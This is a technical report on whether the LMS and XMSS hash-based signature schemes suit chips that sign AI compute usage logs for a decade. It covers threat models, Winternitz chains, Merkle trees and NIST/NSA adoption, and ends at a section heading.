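# Stateful Hash-Based Signatures (LMS and XMSS) for Signing Multi-Year Compute Usage Logs

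## Compute usage logs and what their signatures must withstand

A compute usage log is an append-only record of how much a chip computed and when, kept by the chip or a device beside it. Researchers in AI governance want such logs because training a very capable AI model takes an enormous amount of computation on specialised chips. An outside party who could trust the logs could check what the chips' owner had trained. Each entry would carry a digital signature, a short piece of data that only the chip could have produced. Some signatures would have to resist forgery years after the chip made them, and whoever holds the chip in the meantime may have a reason to alter the log.

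LMS (Leighton–Micali Signatures) and XMSS (the eXtended Merkle Signature Scheme) are signature schemes whose security depends only on hash functions. They are candidates for signing compute usage logs because cryptographers expect hash functions to remain secure against quantum computers. Their drawback is that each private key consists of a limited number of one-time keys, and the signer must keep track of which ones it has used. The question here is whether these constraints are acceptable for a chip that signs for ten years, often in the hands of the party being audited.

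### What the chip would record, and for whom

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out an early and detailed design. At random moments, the chip's firmware (the low-level code that runs the chip) briefly pauses the work, copies the neural network weights in memory to storage that the owner controls, and computes a short fingerprint of the copy. The moments must be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The firmware may then write the fingerprint to on-chip memory that nothing else can write to, and an inspector reads it during a visit. Alternatively, the chip signs the fingerprint, sends it to a server that the inspectors trust, and waits for an acknowledgement before resuming work. Later, the inspectors ask the owner for the copied weights and a record of the training run that produced them.

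Other designs count operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and reports that NVIDIA's H100 chip already has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, link traffic and power draw. But engineers built those counters for debugging, and anyone with access to the firmware interfaces can reach them, so Ansari rates them the weakest option against an adversary. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, likewise find that current chips offer little telemetry an outsider can trust. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would add a separate "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-resistant enclosure to monitor the AI chip, keep accurate time and sign certificates about what the chip had done. The companion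 overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), treats the number of operations that went into a model as the simplest starting claim. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds logs of traffic between chips, which a verifier could compare with the workloads the owner declared.

A plausible entry would therefore hold a serial number, a time, a count of operations since the previous entry and perhaps a memory fingerprint. No chip produces such entries to a standard suitable for a treaty. Ansari puts on-chip metering at the research stage and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years and wide deployment a further 4 years. Signing an entry also does not correct a count that the meter got wrong.

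The device holder physically possesses the chip and may want to falsify the log. The verifier checks the signatures, possibly years later. Shavit considers a company answering to its own government, and governments checking one another under an international agreement. He assumes that the device holder is a "covert" adversary, one who will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that a developer may want to prove which chips trained a model and for how long, and that a cloud provider may want to prove that no unreported training run happened on its machines.

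A logging chip is hard to secure because it must keep its signing key secret inside hardware that the audited party can probe at leisure. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a chip that stops working unless it receives fresh signed licences from a regulator. That chip doesn't need to hold a secret because it only checks signatures. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify theft of a chip's private key as the main security issue for chips that report their own location, and the same reasoning applies to usage logs. Shavit does not expect on-chip defences to hold against a well-resourced owner with unlimited access. Shavit's proposal relies instead on physical inspection of randomly chosen chips, since most hardware attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide.

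### Hashes, signatures and chains

A hash function H takes a bit string of any length and returns a bit string of fixed length, called the digest. In symbols, H: {0,1}\* → {0,1}^ℓ, with ℓ = 256 for the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same digest. For a cryptographic hash function, nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a given digest, or two different inputs that yield the same one. H uses no key, and anyone can compute it.

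A digital signature scheme uses a pair of keys. The signer generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it distributes. The signer uses the private key to sign a message, in practice by hashing the message and signing the digest. Anyone with the public key can then check whether the signature is valid for that message. The scheme is secure if someone who has the public key and many genuine signatures still cannot produce a valid signature on a new message.

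An append-only log is one to which the logger can add entries, but in which nobody can alter or remove an old entry without the change showing. The usual tool is a hash chain. If eᵢ is the i-th entry, the chip computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where ‖ means that the two strings are joined end to end. Altering entry 500 changes h₅₀₀, which changes h₅₀₁, and so on to the end. A verifier with a trustworthy copy of the latest digest can recompute the chain and detect any alteration, deletion or reordering before that point.

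The trustworthy copy is necessary because H is public. Without it, a device holder could alter entry 500, recompute every later digest and present a consistent chain. *AMORT-V1* (2026), a design for industrial controllers that repeatedly report on their own condition, describes another limit: a log can establish that a record belongs to a certain history, but not which device produced the record. The chip therefore also signs the digests, which ties the entries ordered by the hash chain to a device. Rewriting entry 500 without detection now requires the private key, and one signature on hᵢ covers every entry up to the i-th.

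### Why keeping records for years changes the requirement

Shavit's inspections cover only the past few months, but older entries may still be needed, partly because inspectors sample few chips. Shavit estimates that catching training runs of about 10²⁵ operations with 90% probability requires inspecting 771 chips a year, for an owner with 100,000 chips that each take a snapshot about every ten days. At that rate, a given chip has roughly a 7% chance of being inspected at all in ten years. If its log stays on the chip, most entries will be old before anyone reads them, if anyone ever does.

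Legal thresholds also make old log entries relevant. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari lists ways around such a threshold, including enlarging a model after a first training run that stayed below it. An auditor adding up the runs behind a model may therefore need entries from several years. Scher and Thiergart describe a related method, "compute accounting", in which a data centre documents what its chips did and then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. If an old entry loses its credibility, the chip-hours it covered become unexplained again.

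A signature on an archived log entry has to resist forgery for as long as anyone might need to verify the entry, not just for seconds, as on a live connection. It has to last that long because an ordinary signature doesn't prove when it was made. Suppose a chip signs an entry dated March 2027, and in 2035 someone learns to compute private keys from public keys in that scheme. That person can then write and sign a different entry for March 2027 that passes every check, even though the scheme was secure when the chip signed the genuine one.

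If a party the verifier trusts copied the latest digest before the signature scheme failed, the hash chain still protects all earlier entries by itself. Shavit's central server could keep such a copy. But Shavit also suggests on-chip storage for data centres that allow no outside communication, and there the verifier may have only the device holder's copy of the log and its signatures to rely on.

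Quantum computers are the best-understood threat to today's signature schemes. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large integers, and ECDSA (the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm) on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem. Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, would solve both on a sufficiently large and reliable quantum computer. *Quantum-Resistant Cryptography* (Preuß Mattsson, Smeets and Thormarker, 2021) estimates that this would take hours, while Grover's algorithm, the quantum attack that applies to hash functions, would need many billions of years on a similar machine. According to the paper, it was very unclear in 2021 when, or whether, anyone would build such a machine. Even so, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that a US executive order moved the federal deadline for completing the switch to quantum-resistant cryptography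 from 2035 to 2030. A chip that starts a ten-year log in 2027 would still be signing in 2037, seven years after that deadline.

Advances in mathematics can also break signature schemes. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so the announcement does not establish that anyone can forge an RSA or ECDSA signature. They also said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards body.

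The newer schemes share some of this uncertainty. Otto reports that in separate research that week, Anthropic weakened the mathematical case for ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard based on lattices, without finding a practical break. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, another signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, though it affected no production system. This uncertainty is awkward for a log signer because the scheme may be built into hardware. Ansari notes that when such an algorithm falls out of favour, the owner has to replace the hardware.

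The published proposals for chip logging leave the choice of signature scheme open, and none appears to name LMS or XMSS. Shavit refers only to the chip's private key. Petrie uses ECDSA in the main off-switch design but advises that some of the circuits be quantum resistant, and Petrie and Aarne want public-key cryptography that is "ideally quantum secure". The closest discussions are in neighbouring fields. *MAGIQ* (2026), a governance system for AI software agents, covers XMSS, and *AMORT-V1* compares the overhead of LMS and XMSS with that of other post-quantum schemes for its controllers. The case for or against using LMS or XMSS in a compute log therefore has to draw on evidence from other uses, especially firmware signing.

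### Four threats

A signature scheme can stop one kind of cheating and do nothing about another, so it helps to keep four threats apart.

- An outsider forges entries. The forger has the public key and old signatures but never had the private key. Any sound scheme stops this today, and the open question is whether it still will in year ten.
- A thief of the current key rewrites the past. Shavit warns of side-channel attacks, which recover a key from traces such as a chip's power use, as a way to fake logs. With an ordinary scheme, a key stolen in year eight signs an entry dated year two without difficulty. Schemes with forward security rule this out.
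- The device holder produces two histories. No theft is necessary: the holder returns the signer to an earlier stored state, or runs two copies of it, and shows one log to a regulator and another to a treaty partner. Both logs pass every check. Signing the log does not prevent this while the verifiers are isolated from one another, as *AMORT-V1* acknowledges. With LMS or XMSS the same trick can make the signer use a one-time key twice, which endangers the key itself.
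- Someone drops entries. A gap in the middle breaks the hash chain, but a missing tail does not. A log that ends on a Tuesday looks the same whether the holder deleted Wednesday or switched the chip off. A fixed signing schedule at least makes the silence visible, and a covert adversary has to explain it.

### The reference log

The running example in this report is one chip that logs for ten years, with a signature either every minute or every hour. Ten years contain 10 × 365.25 × 24 × 60 = 5,259,600 minutes, so the log needs about 5.26 million signatures at one per minute, or about 87,700 at one per hour.

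Petrie assumes five years of use per chip. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation of AI chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches, although older chips can still do other work. At Shavit's example rate of one snapshot every ten days, a decade of logs would need only about 365 signatures.

The argument for signing more often is that the record of a chip's activity since its last signature is unprotected. Shavit puts an H100 at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ in an hour, which is a trivial amount for one chip. But an owner who lost the records of the same hour from 100,000 chips running at full speed could hide 3.6 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than the 3.14 × 10²³ used to train GPT-3. With a signature every minute, one lost interval across those chips could hide at most 6 × 10²¹ operations.

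## How LMS and XMSS build a signature from hashes

LMS and XMSS both use a one-time signature scheme, in which each key signs a single digest, and a hash tree that combines thousands or millions of one-time public keys into one short public key. Ralph Merkle proposed schemes of this kind in 1979. LMS follows a 1995 version by Leighton and Micali, whose patent has expired, and XMSS is based on a 2011 paper by Buchmann, Dahmen and Huelsing.

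*Leighton-Micali Hash-Based Signatures* (McGrew, Curcio and Fluhrer, 2019), which engineers usually cite as RFC 8554, specifies LMS. *XMSS* (Huelsing, Butin and colleagues, 2018), published as RFC 8391, specifies XMSS. Both are informational documents from a cryptography research group in the Internet Research Task Force, not Internet standards. In both, the group states that it is confident in the schemes' security against quantum computers, provided that developers prevent a signer from using the same key state twice. For US federal agencies, *Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes* (Cooper, Apon and colleagues, 2020), published as NIST SP 800-208, selects the permitted variants and adds rules for generating keys.

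### Signing one digit with a Winternitz chain

The signer hashes the message and writes the digest as a string of digits in some base b. It then signs each digit separately with a Winternitz chain, which has nothing to do with the hash chain that links log entries. For each digit, the signer picks a random secret x and hashes it b − 1 times:

x → H(x) → H²(x) → … → Hᵇ⁻¹(x),

where H²(x) means H(H(x)). The secret x is the private key for that digit, and the last value is the public key. To sign the digit N, the signer reveals Hᴺ(x). The verifier hashes the revealed value another b − 1 − N times and checks that the result equals the public key.

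With b = 4, for example, the public key is H³(x). The signer signs the digit 1 by revealing H(x), and the verifier hashes that value twice to reach H³(x).

This is not yet secure, because a forger can raise a digit. Anyone who sees H(x), the signature on the digit 1, can hash it once to get a valid signature on 2, or twice to get one on 3. Lowering the digit to 0 would require finding x from H(x), which means inverting the hash function.

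### The checksum

To stop a forger from raising digits, the signer adds up how far each digit falls short of the maximum. For a digest with digits N₀, N₁, … the checksum is

C = Σ (b − 1 − Nₖ).

The signer also writes C in base b and signs its digits with additional chains. If a forger raises any digit of the digest without lowering another, C gets smaller. A smaller number written with the same number of digits has at least one smaller digit, so the forger would have to run one of the checksum's chains backwards.

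Cooper and colleagues work through a short example, the 32-bit digest 63F1E90B in base 16. Its eight digits are 6, 3, 15, 1, 14, 9, 0 and 11, which add up to 59. Eight digits could add up to at most 8 × 15 = 120, so the checksum is 120 − 59 = 61, or 3D in hexadecimal. The signature consists of ten values, one from each of ten chains:

| Part | Digit | Value revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | 6 | H⁶(x₀) |
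| Digest | 3 | H³(x₁) |
| Digest | F | H¹⁵(x₂) |
| Digest | 1 | H(x₃) |
| Digest | E | H¹⁴(x₄) |
| Digest | 9 | H⁹(x₅) |
| Digest | 0 | x₆ |
| Digest | B | H¹¹(x₇) |
| Checksum | 3 | H³(x₈) |
| Checksum | D | H¹³(x₉) |

The digit 0 exposes the secret x₆ itself, and the digit F reveals only the public key of its chain. Neither is a problem as long as this key never signs another digest.

Suppose a forger wants to change the first digit from 6 to 7. Hashing H⁶(x₀) once gives the right value for that digit. But the digit sum is now 60 and the checksum 3C, so the forger also needs H¹²(x₉) and has only H¹³(x₉). Raising the digits by 14 in total would turn the checksum into 2F. The forger could then compute the value for its last digit, which rises from D to F, but not for its first digit, which falls from 3 to 2. If the forger lowers some digit of the digest to keep the checksum high, they have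 to run the chain for that digit backwards.

The key can safely sign only one digest because a second signature would reveal more values from the same chains, which a forger could use.

A real digest has 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal digits. The checksum can then be as large as 64 × 15 = 960, which takes three more digits, for a total of 67 chains. LMS lets the designer choose among four digit sizes, and McGrew and colleagues give the number of chains and the work for each:

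| Bits per digit | Base b | Chains for digest | Chains for checksum | Total chains | Hash calls to make one public key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 256 | 9 | 265 | 266 |
| 2 | 4 | 128 | 5 | 133 | 400 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 3 | 67 | 1,006 |
| 8 | 256 | 32 | 2 | 34 | 8,671 |

A signature contains one value per chain, so larger digits make it shorter by reducing the number of chains. They also make signing slower, because the chains get longer much faster than their number falls. Signing and verifying each take about half the listed number of hash calls on average.

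### One public key for millions of one-time keys

A chip that signs every minute for ten years needs about 5.26 million one-time keys. Giving the verifier that many public keys in advance would be impractical, so both schemes use a hash tree. The signer hashes each one-time public key to get a leaf, hashes the leaves in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. The root is the long-term public key. A tree of height h has 2ʰ leaves.

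With eight one-time public keys K₀ to K₇, the tree has height 3. Here is the part that matters for a signature made with leaf 2:

```
                        t0-7  (root)
                 /                  \
             t0-3                    t4-7 *
           /      \                /       \
       t01 *       t23           t45       t67
      /   \       /   \         /   \     /   \
    t0    t1    t2    t3 *    t4    t5  t6    t7
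                |
                K2
```

The verifier already has the root from a trustworthy source. The signer supplies the Winternitz signature and the authentication path, which consists of the three nodes marked with an asterisk. The verifier then proceeds as follows.

1. It completes the Winternitz chains from the revealed values, which gives a candidate for K₂.
2. It hashes the candidate to get t₂ = H(K₂).
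3. It computes t₂₃ = H(t₂ ‖ t₃), using t₃ from the path.
4. It computes t₀₋₃ = H(t₀₁ ‖ t₂₃), using t₀₁ from the path.
5. It computes t₀₋₇ = H(t₀₋₃ ‖ t₄₋₇), using t₄₋₇ from the path, and accepts the signature if the result equals the root.

The leaf index determines the order of the two inputs at each step. Leaf index 2 is 010 in binary. Reading the bits from the right, the verifier puts its own value on the left in step 3 (bit 0), on the right in step 4 (bit 1), and on the left in step 5 (bit 0).

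The verifier does not need to know K₂ beforehand. If the message, a chain value or a node in the path is wrong, the computation ends at a different root. A forger who makes up a new one-time key would have to find path values that still lead to the genuine root, which means finding a second input to one of the tree's hashes that gives the same output.

The path grows slowly as the number of leaves increases. A tree with 2²³ leaves (about 8.4 million) would cover the minute-by-minute reference log, and each signature would need only 23 path values. Setting up the key takes the most computation, because the signer must generate every one-time public key before it can calculate the root. With base-16 digits, this takes more than eight billion hash calls.

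### What a signature contains

An LMS or XMSS signature has four main parts:

- the leaf index, a four-byte number in a single-tree signature, which starts at 0 and rises by one with each signature
- the randomizer, a random or random-looking value that the signer mixes into the message before hashing it
- the chain values, for example 67 of them with base-16 digits and a 256-bit hash
- the authentication path, with one node for each level of the tree below the root.

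The public key contains the root and a value unique to the key pair. In LMS, it also contains short codes that identify the parameter set.

Both schemes include the leaf index in the input when they hash the message. LMS computes the digest as

Q = H(I ‖ q ‖ D ‖ C ‖ message),

where I is a 16-byte identifier for the tree, q is the leaf index, D is a fixed marker for this use of the hash and C is the randomizer. XMSS hashes the randomizer, the root and the index together with the message. For a compute usage log, this means that a device holder cannot take a signature made with leaf 500 and relabel it as leaf 501. The digest would change and the signature would fail.

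The randomizer guards against collisions, pairs of different messages with the same digest. Finding a collision for an n-bit hash function takes about 2^(n/2) attempts, far fewer than the 2ⁿ needed to match the digest of one given message. Without a randomizer, someone who could influence what the chip signs might prepare a colliding pair, get the harmless message signed and attach its signature to the other. A device holder has some influence over the log entries because it chooses the chip's workloads. Because the signer picks the randomizer only when it signs, nobody else can prepare such a pair in advance.

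As Cooper and colleagues point out, the randomizer does not protect against the signer itself. A device holder who had taken over the signing hardware could try many randomizers until two different log entries gave the same digest. One signature would then be valid for both entries, with the same leaf index, and the holder could decide later which entry to show. With a 192-bit hash function, this takes about 2⁹⁶, or 8 × 10²⁸, hash computations. That is about 8,000 times the number of operations in a 10²⁵-operation training run, and each hash computation takes many operations. The attack is unlikely, but Cooper and colleagues do not rule it out for a signer with extremely large computing resources, and the owners of AI data centres are the most likely to have them. A 256-bit hash function raises the number of hash computations to 2¹²⁸, so it is safer for a log.

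### Trees that sign other trees

A multi-tree key avoids most of the work of setting up one very large tree. The leaves of the top tree sign the roots of lower trees, and the leaves of the bottom trees sign the messages. Only the root of the top tree goes into the public key. The LMS version is called HSS (Hierarchical Signature System) and allows up to 8 levels, while the XMSS version, XMSS^MT, allows up to 12.

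McGrew and colleagues describe a three-level key in which every tree has height 10. It can sign 2³⁰ (more than a billion) messages, but the signer computes only 1,024 one-time public keys before publishing the root. A single tree with the same capacity would require computing all 2³⁰ first. The signer generates lower trees when it needs them. When a bottom tree runs out of unused leaves, the signer discards it, generates another and signs the new root with the next leaf of the tree above.

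In exchange, signatures become longer and slower to verify. Each must contain a one-time signature and an authentication path for every level, so the verifier can work from the message up to the top root.

An XMSS^MT key with a total height of 20 in two layers has one top tree and 1,024 bottom trees, each with 1,024 leaves. XMSS^MT uses a single index for the whole key. Index 5,000 equals 4 × 1,024 + 904, so it refers to leaf 904 of bottom tree 4. Leaf 4 of the top tree signs the root of bottom tree 4. If this key signs the hourly reference log, each bottom tree lasts 1,024 hours, or about 43 days, and ten years of signatures use 86 of the 1,024 bottom trees.

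An HSS signature instead carries a separate leaf index for each level. HSS treats each tree as an independent LMS key with its own identifier, and trees at different levels may have different heights and digit sizes. In XMSS^MT, all trees have the same height and share one public seed. Its upper trees also sign the roots of the trees below without hashing them first, because a root is already as short as a digest.

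### Computing the one-time keys from a seed

A one-time private key consists of 67 secrets of 32 bytes each, or 2,144 bytes in total. Storing all the keys for the minute-by-minute log would take about 11 gigabytes of secret memory. In practice, the signer stores a short secret seed and recomputes each one-time private key from it when needed.

For LMS, McGrew and colleagues give this formula in an appendix:

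x_q[i] = H(I ‖ u32str(q) ‖ u16str(i) ‖ u8str(0xff) ‖ SEED).

Here x_q[i] is the secret at the start of chain i for leaf q, and I is the identifier of the tree. The functions u32str, u16str and u8str write a number as four, two and one bytes, respectively. The byte 0xff (255) is in the position where the input for a Winternitz chain step has its step number. Step numbers never exceed 254, so the input for deriving a secret can't be the same as the input for a chain step.

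The LMS specification makes this method optional, but Cooper and colleagues require it. They also require a separate random seed and identifier for each LMS tree, including each tree in an HSS key.

XMSS leaves the method open too. Huelsing and colleagues suggest deriving a separate seed for each leaf from the main secret and then the chain secrets from that. Cooper and colleagues replace this with a single step:

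sk[j] = PRFkeygen(S_XMSS, SEED ‖ ADRS),

where sk[j] is the secret for chain j, S_XMSS is the secret seed, SEED is a public value and ADRS is an address that encodes the tree, the leaf and the chain. With 256-bit SHA-256, the function is

PRFkeygen(KEY, M) = SHA-256(toByte(4, 32) ‖ KEY ‖ M),

where toByte(4, 32) is the number 4 written as 32 bytes. The names are a trap for implementers, because SEED is secret in LMS and public in XMSS.

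Neither formula uses the secrets of earlier leaves, so the signer can compute the key for any leaf directly from the secret seed. A thief who obtains the seed can do the same, even for leaves the signer has already used, which matters for protecting old log entries.

### How LMS and XMSS differ

The formulas for chains and trees above are simplified. Both schemes add a prefix to the input of every hash call, recording which key it belongs to and where in the structure the call occurs. In LMS, the prefix for a step in a Winternitz chain consists of the tree identifier, the leaf index, the chain number and the step number. A chain of three steps is then

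H(p₃ ‖ H(p₂ ‖ H(p₁ ‖ x))),

with a different prefix p at each step.

Prefixes prevent a forger from attacking many signatures at once. If 100,000 chips each signed every minute for ten years, they would produce about 5.3 × 10¹¹ message digests, or roughly 2³⁹. If every chip used the same hash function without prefixes, each guess could match any of those digests, and the expected search would shrink from 2²⁵⁶ to 2²¹⁷ attempts. That reduction would be tolerable with a 256-bit hash function but more worrying with a shorter one. With a prefix that depends on the key and the leaf, the forger has to choose one target for each guess.

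XMSS also combines each hash input with a bitmask, a pseudorandom string of the same length. One step of a Winternitz chain in XMSS looks like this:

next value = F(KEY, value ⊕ BM),

where F is a version of the hash function that takes a key, and ⊕ flips each bit of the value where the mask BM has a 1. XMSS computes both KEY and BM by hashing the public SEED with the address of the step. Inside the tree, it uses two masks, one for the left input and one for the right. The masks make the inputs look random, which allows a security proof with weaker assumptions about the hash function.

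They also add computation time. In LMS, the prefix and a 32-byte chain value total 55 bytes, which SHA-256 can process in one run of its compression function. McGrew and colleagues count four runs for the same step in XMSS and conclude that HSS is roughly four times faster, though XMSS signatures are slightly shorter at the same security and capacity. They designed the LMS specification, but the count follows directly from the definitions of the two schemes.

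LMS and XMSS also define w differently. In LMS, w is the number of bits in a digit, while in XMSS it is the base. LMS with w = 4 and XMSS with w = 16 therefore use the same digits.

| | LMS and HSS | XMSS and XMSS^MT |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of w | Bits per digit | Base of the digits |
| Values of w that NIST allows | 1, 2, 4 or 8 | 16 |
| Added to each hash input | Prefix | Prefix and bitmask |
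| Turning the chain ends into a leaf | Hashes them all together, then hashes the result | Hashes them in pairs in a small separate tree |
| Heights of a single tree that NIST allows | 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 | 10, 16 or 20 |
| Maximum number of levels | 8 | 12 |
| SEED | Secret | Public |

NIST permits both schemes to use either SHA-256 or SHAKE256, a hash function from the newer SHA-3 family, with outputs of 256 or 192 bits. *Additional Parameter Sets for HSS/LMS Hash-Based Signatures* (Fluhrer and Dang, 2025) extends the LMS specification with parameter sets that use other hash functions, some of which make signatures much shorter.

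### What the security rests on

To forge a signature without the private key, an attacker has to break one of two properties of the hash function. Preimage resistance means that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, so an attacker cannot run a Winternitz chain backwards. Second-preimage resistance, which means that nobody can find another input with the same output as a given one, stops an attacker from moving a signature to a different message or adding a new key to the tree.

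Huelsing and colleagues call these assumptions minimal. Any scheme that signs messages of arbitrary length already depends on a hash function, and LMS and XMSS need nothing else. RSA, ECDSA and ML-DSA each also depend on the difficulty of a mathematical problem that someone might solve. Having only one component that could fail is an advantage for records that must remain credible for a decade.

Finding a preimage of a 256-bit hash by trial and error takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. On a quantum computer, Grover's algorithm needs roughly the square root of that, 2¹²⁸, which is still infeasible. Huelsing and colleagues therefore rate their 256-bit parameter sets at 128 bits of security against quantum attack. By the same arithmetic, a 192-bit hash provides 96 bits. A designer can offset Grover's algorithm by doubling the length of the digest.

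These figures hold for generic attacks, which treat the hash function as a black box. Variants of Grover's algorithm are the best possible quantum attacks of that type. Someone could still discover a weakness in SHA-256 itself. Huelsing and colleagues acknowledge that researchers understand quantum attacks on specific hash functions less well than classical ones, and advise abandoning a hash function as soon as someone finds an attack significantly better than the generic ones.

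Researchers have proved both schemes secure, under somewhat different assumptions. The LMS proofs use the random oracle model, which replaces the hash function with an imaginary public table of random outputs. Real hash functions are not random tables, so the proof rules out attacks on the structure of LMS but not attacks on SHA-256 itself. McGrew and colleagues quote the resulting bound from a 2017 paper by Fluhrer. If there are at most 2⁶⁴ LMS keys and an attacker can request signatures and call the compression function up to 2¹²⁰ times, the probability of even one forgery is below 2⁻¹²⁹. Another proof covers attackers who can query the table with a quantum computer.

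The original XMSS proof of 2011 did not use random oracles. It assumed only that one family of functions was pseudorandom and another was second-preimage resistant. The proof for the current version relies partly on random oracles, because XMSS now generates the bitmasks from a public seed. For the hashes in the chains and the tree, the proof assumes that second preimages of a real hash function remain hard to find when the attacker has many targets under many different keys.

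Huelsing and colleagues add a statistical condition that most outputs of the chain function have at least two inputs. A forger who inverts such an output has a good chance of getting a different value from the signer's. That value is a second preimage, which the proof assumes is infeasible to find. The newer analysis that Cooper and colleagues summarise uses a "decisional" assumption, under which an attacker cannot tell whether a given input has a second preimage.

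XMSS therefore idealises less of the hash function than LMS does. Cooper and colleagues still consider the two schemes' assumptions substantially similar and deserving of essentially equal confidence, and they advise choosing between the schemes mainly for efficiency and other practical reasons.

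## Why firmware signing adopted these schemes, and how log signing differs

A device that accepts firmware updates must check that each one comes from the manufacturer, because anyone who can replace the firmware controls the device. The manufacturer signs each release, and the device checks the signature with a built-in public key. US agencies approved LMS and XMSS with firmware signing in mind, so a chip designer cannot assume the approval covers signing compute usage logs.

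### How NIST and the NSA approved them

NIST's interest in these schemes dates from its first public workshop on post-quantum security. According to NIST's project page, *Stateful Hash-Based Signatures*, participants wanted a standard early because researchers already understood the technology well. The schemes need state, so they did not fit the programming interface that NIST had specified for post-quantum signatures, and NIST set up a separate project for them. It asked for comments on XMSS and LMS in June 2018, asked in February 2019 how to prevent misuse, and published SP 800-208 in October 2020.

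Cooper and colleagues state in SP 800-208 that stateful schemes are not suitable for general use. They intend them mainly for applications with three characteristics:

1. The application needs a signature scheme in the near future.
2. The implementation will have a long lifetime.
3. Switching to a different scheme after deployment would not be practical.

One example is a small device that will stay in use for decades and need authentic firmware updates throughout, even though its signature-checking code may be impossible to change once it ships.

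The National Security Agency (NSA) sets cryptographic rules for US national security systems, which include most systems that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies run. In 2022 it announced CNSA 2.0, a list of quantum-resistant algorithms for those systems. The NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) explains why the list includes LMS and XMSS for firmware. NIST had standardised them first, and government testing was already available. Firmware was also urgent, because a device's signature-checking code often stays the same for the device's whole life. Cryptographers had studied hash-based schemes for a long time. The schemes are slow and require the signer to keep state, but this causes little trouble in firmware signing.

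The NSA approves LMS and XMSS only for signing software and firmware, so a national security system would need separate permission to use either one for a compute usage log. The approval excludes the multi-tree versions and SLH-DSA, a stateless hash-based scheme that NIST standardised in 2024. Of the LMS and XMSS parameter sets, the NSA prefers LMS with a 192-bit version of SHA-256. ML-DSA is the general-purpose signature scheme on the NSA's list of approved algorithms. The list doesn't bind civilian regulators or treaty bodies, but chip makers that sell to the US government have a reason to build what it requires.

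### Where adoption stands

From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must comply with CNSA 2.0 unless the NSA makes an exception. By the end of 2030, agencies must phase out equipment that cannot comply. Otto reports that on 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators to move faster and to make sure they can replace algorithms later. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* that the agency also warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later.

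In *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*, an NSA presentation from March, Stern (2026) still lists LMS and XMSS for firmware and anticipates no major revisions to the list. Stern advises hardware makers that new products probably need a quantum-resistant signature for the root of trust, the component that checks the first code a device runs. The NSA also planned to rewrite all its protection profiles, the requirements that commercial security products must meet, by the end of 2026. Each would then require at least quantum-resistant updates.

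Products existed well before these deadlines. According to the NSA, validated implementations of both schemes were available by December 2024. In November 2024, engineers described some of their employers' deployments on NIST's post-quantum mailing list, in reply to Moody's *Update on SP 800-208* (2024). Crypto4A makes hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that store keys and sign with them. Jim Goodman, who works there, wrote that the company had used HSS since 2018 to secure its own modules, including for firmware signing and attestation. Stefan-Lukas Gazdag of the German security company genua wrote that it had introduced XMSS for software updates in 2017 and 2018. Attestation, in which a device signs statements about its identity or condition, is closer to compute logging than firmware signing is, but Goodman gave no signing rates.

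ML-DSA is an alternative to LMS and XMSS for signing firmware. The original CNSA 2.0 announcement was unclear about whether it could be used this way, and the NSA clarified this only in May 2024, according to a reply to Stern's *New FAQ for CNSA 2.0* (2024). The agency did not want manufacturers to wait for validated ML-DSA products, but it considers ML-DSA reasonable for a signer that needs more signatures than one LMS or XMSS key can supply, or that spreads signing over several machines.

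Sebastien Riou of PQShield, a cryptography company, based the choice of scheme on the size of the code. Riou preferred LMS for a first-stage bootloader measured in kilobytes, where every microsecond of start-up matters. For a device that goes on to start a system such as Linux, Riou would choose ML-DSA and ECDSA, because hashing such a large image accounts for most of the time whichever scheme is used. By that reasoning, one chip could use LMS for its first boot stage and ML-DSA for the later ones.

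Others on the mailing list were less optimistic about the future of the stateful schemes. Simo Sorce of Red Hat asked why anyone should make LMS easier to use now that SLH-DSA exists. John Mattsson called LMS and XMSS a temporary step and pointed out that a draft of Norway's official recommendations omitted them. The Norwegian authority replied that its final version would include them, though not for general use. Jeff Andersen had asked the NSA to accept SLH-DSA for secure boot, without success.

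Since then, NIST (2026) has published a draft with six additional SLH-DSA parameter sets for uses such as firmware signing. These give shorter signatures and faster verification but limit each key to 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) signatures. *Hash-Based Signatures* (Wiggers, Bashiri and colleagues, 2026), official guidance from the Internet Engineering Task Force, recommends stateless schemes for most applications. It describes LMS and XMSS as appropriate where the stateless schemes are too slow or too large and the operator can control the signing environment very tightly.

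### The planned revision of SP 800-208

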